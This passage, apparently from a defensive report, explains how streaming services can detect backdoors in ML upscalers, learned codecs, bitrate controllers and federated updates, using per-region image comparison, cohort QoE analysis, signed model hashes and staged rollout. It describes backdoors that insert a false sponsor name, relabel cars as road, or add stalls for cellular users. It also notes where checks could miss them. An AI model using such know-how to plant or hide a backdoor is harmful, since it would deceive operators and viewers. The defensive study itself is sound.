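A streaming service has no perfect original to compare an upscaler's output with, but it can shrink the output and compare that with the input. This would expose a backdoor that replaces the whole picture. To catch a smaller change, the service would have to compare the picture area by area. If a false sponsor's name covered 1% of the frame with a typical error of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, the PSNR would be about 30 dB for the whole frame but only 10 dB in that area.

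Comparing pictures would probably miss the codec backdoor that makes software label cars as road, because the normal and triggered outputs differ so little. The operator of that software could instead run it on pictures from both the learned codec and a trusted one. If most car pixels changed to road with only one of the codecs, the difference would be worth investigating.

**QoE by network type and device.** Cellular viewers often have more stalls than broadband viewers for ordinary reasons, so a company should compare each group with similar viewers who still have the previous algorithm. If it can only compare results before and after an update, it can subtract the change among unaffected viewers. In MAFL's simulation, rebuffering rose by 6.54 seconds per minute for the cellular target and 0.36 for the broadband clients. A fault that affected everyone equally could not cause this difference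 of 6.18 seconds per minute.

Separating reports by device matters for codecs and upscalers because an altered decoder might exist in only one model of television. Playback statistics alone might not reveal the problem, since a device can show a ruined picture without stalling. The first sign might be a sudden rise in viewers leaving early on that model. The company would need enough sessions in each group to detect such a rise, and could still miss a backdoor aimed at an unusual combination of network and device.

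**Control over models and updates.** A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the supplier digitally signs the hash, a company can confirm that it has received the model the supplier released. This would stop someone from swapping the encoder or editing the weights in transit, but it would not help if the supplier had planted the backdoor.

Vyas and colleagues recommend checking the whole supply chain, including the software used for training. One of their attacks hides in a component that stores experience during reinforcement learning, so a team that retrained with the same component would plant the backdoor again. Vyas and colleagues also cite a real case of a malicious software package, torchtriton, which got into developers' systems because the installer gave it precedence over the legitimate one.

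In federated learning, the service can restrict which devices contribute and limit the size of their updates. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the service still receives the combined model and can test it before release. It could then give the new model to a small random share of players on each connection type and keep the old one ready in case their playback gets worse.
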